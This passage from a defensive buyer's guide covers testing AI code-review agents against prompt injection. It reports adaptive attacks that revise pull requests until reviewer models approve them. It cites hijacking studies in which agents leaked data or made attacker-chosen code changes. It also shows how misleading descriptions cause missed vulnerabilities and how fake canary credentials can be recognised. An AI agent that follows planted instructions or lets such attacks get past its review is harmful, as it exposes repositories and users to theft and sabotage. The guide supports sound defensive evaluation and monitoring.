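Reassuring research results call for the same caution. Gong and colleagues reported no false rejections in 198 reviews of genuine repairs, but the reviews came from six reviewer set-ups judging the same 33 repairs. For any one set-up, no errors in 33 cases is still consistent with a false rejection rate of almost 9%.

To compare a tool's results under two descriptions of the same code, the tester should count the cases where the verdict changed. If the tool fails to report six vulnerabilities only with the misleading text and none only with the neutral text, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With five vulnerabilities, it would occur about 6% of the time. A small test can therefore fail to distinguish a real loss of several findings from chance.

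Calculations based on test results don't account for attacks that nobody tried. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, and a new attack designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model dates from 2024, but testing a tool only against existing attacks can still understate its risk.

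### Why repeated attempts don't follow the simple formula

In the study by Gong and colleagues, revising the code succeeded in 6.3% of cases in the first round. If every later round had the same independent chance of success, 1 − (1 − 0.063)⁵, or 27.8%, of cases would succeed within five rounds. The researchers observed 20.8%.

The formula treats every case as equally difficult, but the attacker tends to succeed on the easiest cases first, leaving the harder ones for later rounds. In the extreme case where the reviewer always missed the same 6.3% of vulnerabilities and always caught the rest, five identical attempts would still succeed in only 6.3% of cases. The actual attempts also differed from one another, because the attacker learned from each rejection, which raises the chance of success, and the reviewer could see its earlier objections, which may lower it.

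Alexopoulos and colleagues ran further experiments that separate these effects for Claude Code. The table compares the observed results with those the formula predicts from the approval rate per attempt.

| What the attacker did | Formula's prediction | Cases approved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted the same neutral pull request ten times | 36% | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Wrote ten new drafts without feedback | 79% | 4 of 9 (44%) |
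| Revised the rejected draft using feedback, up to four times | 46%, using the rate for new drafts | 9 of 9 (100%) |

The formula predicted too much success for blind repetition and too little for an attacker who received feedback. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. CAISI's results fit the same pattern. Trying five kinds of attack 25 times each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%.

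A buyer should test repeated attacks directly and report the share of cases in which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts, with and without feedback. It should also report results separately for each kind of harm, as CAISI recommends, because an average can hide a rare theft of private data among frequent but harmless successes.

### Test suites a buyer can use

Researchers have published several suites that save a buyer some of this work. None covers all three measurements well.

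| Suite | Useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GitInject (Isbarov and colleagues) | Theft and forbidden actions in real GitHub workflows; includes ordinary tasks | A framework with eleven named attacks, not a full survey |
| SEVRA-Bench (Melo and colleagues) | Lost findings under 15 kinds of description, with 1,062 pull requests | No attacker who revises; public vulnerabilities |
| AFCRA-Bench (Gong and colleagues) | Adaptive attacks on 159 vulnerabilities, with repairs and working exploits | Needs technical skill and a model willing to play the attacker |
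| AgentDojo-Inspect (CAISI) | General tests of whether an agent follows planted instructions | Simulated tools, not build pipelines |
| SafeClawArena (Niu and colleagues) | A model for planting and tracing fake credentials | Its 406 tasks target personal assistants |
| Scanner and findings (Nakibly and Babo) | Looking for hidden text in a project; replaying 43 real attacks | Attackers wrote many of them for other agents |

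GitInject is the best starting point for a tool that runs in GitHub Actions, and SEVRA-Bench is the easiest way to test the effect of descriptions. SEVRA-Bench scores are not general detection rates, because Melo and colleagues began with 2,250 pull requests and kept only those that had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano. Their standard prompt also did not mention security, so a buyer should test with the prompt it plans to use.

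### Two invented tools and three repositories

In a hypothetical test, a buyer runs two tools, Fixer and Reader, on 100 vulnerable changes, their repaired versions and 100 different hostile pull requests. Fixer can change branches and repair what it finds, while Reader has read-only access and can only return a report.

| Test result | Fixer | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported, neutral text | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
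| Vulnerabilities reported, misleading text | 84 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Repaired versions wrongly flagged | 12 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Hostile requests that leaked marked data | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Hostile requests that changed code | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Neither tool leaked data in the test, but both could still do so in up to 3% of hostile requests. Reader also changed no code, and that result is much more reliable because its token cannot write to the repository, however the model behaves. Fixer changed code in two of 100 requests, so its true rate could be as high as about 6%.

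The first repository is a public library whose releases go to thousands of users. Suppose it receives 20 accidentally vulnerable changes and ten hostile pull requests a year. Fixer would report 18 of the vulnerable changes and Reader 15. But if each hostile pull request had a 2% chance of getting Fixer to make the attacker's change, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 18%. At 6%, it would be about 46%. These estimates are rough because they assume the attempts are independent, which fits ten unrelated strangers better than one attacker who keeps trying. Three extra findings do not justify that risk if the changes can reach a release. The maintainers should choose Reader, or restrict Fixer to read-only access and test it again, since it may find less when it cannot edit and run code.

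The second is an internal scheduling program written by six colleagues. It accepts no outside contributions and holds no valuable secrets, and a colleague must approve every change. An attacker would first need control of a colleague's account or of a dependency that the tool reads, and a bad edit would still have to pass human review. The team can reasonably accept Fixer, provided the tool cannot approve its own changes.

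The third is a private payment system, where a leak and a missed vulnerability could both be disastrous. Reader has no write access, but it can still send out the source code it reads. It also missed a quarter of the vulnerabilities. The company should reject both standard set-ups. It could test Fixer with read-only access to the code, no access to secrets and a short list of allowed network destinations, and still have a security specialist review changes to payments and logins. If the vendor cannot offer those restrictions, the company should do without the tool.

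### Monitoring after adoption

Canary secrets are fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use one is a warning. They can stay in the real project after testing. According to Chauhan and Revankar's formula, a thief who picks one credential at random from *m* real and *k* fake ones has a *k*/(*m* + *k*) chance of picking a fake. With one real key and three fakes, that is 75%. If the alarm fails one time in ten when a fake is picked, the chance of detection falls to 67.5%.

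The formula fails if the thief can tell which key is real, for example because the workflow file names it. *PHANTOM* (2026) estimated that scanners would recognise as fake 39.1% of fake secrets made from templates, but only 13% of those tailored to an organisation's own style. The tool may report a canary as an exposed password, which is a correct finding. The team should keep a list of its canaries, stored outside the repository, to recognise such reports.

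When a tool runs on the customer's own machines, network logs should record each destination and the amount of data sent. A new destination or an upload much larger than the change under review calls for investigation. A customer of a hosted service has to rely on the code platform's audit log, canaries and records from the vendor.

The team should repeat the tests whenever the model, program, prompt, permissions or connected systems change. Running a smaller set each month can catch changes that the vendor did not announce. This set should include some cases that the team has never sent to the vendor, and the team should compare the results of repeated cases with the previous ones. The team should keep a new permission off until the tool passes the tests for the worst outcome that permission could allow.

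Critical code needs checks that do not depend on the tool. A person should review changes to logins, permissions, encryption and release scripts even when the tool reports nothing. For other code, the team can review a random sample of the changes that the tool cleared. When someone later finds a vulnerability, the team should look up what the tool reported about the change that introduced it. Over time, this builds a record of what the tool missed in the team's own code, which no published benchmark can provide.

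### Withdrawing access after an incident

A canary alarm, an unexplained change or a vendor's breach notice is reason enough to suspend the tool before anyone knows the cause. The team should first disable the triggers and suspend the app, then revoke its tokens. A stolen token can still work elsewhere after the team uninstalls an editor extension or deletes a workflow file.

The team should next replace every secret the tool could reach, including those with no sign of theft. It should save the job logs, network records and platform audit log before they expire, and ask the vendor for its access records. It should also rebuild any machine that ran the tool if an attacker could have run commands on it.

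The investigation should cover everything the tool could have altered during the exposure, including branches, workflow files, caches and published releases. Changes merged based on its reviews need another review by a different method, because revoking a token does not remove a vulnerability that the attack caused the tool to miss. If the team uses the tool again, it should grant the tool fewer permissions at first and add the attack from the incident to its tests.

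Teams should practise withdrawing the tool before they have to. If turning it off for a day would stop all merging, the project depends on it too much, and people will be tempted to leave it running during an incident.
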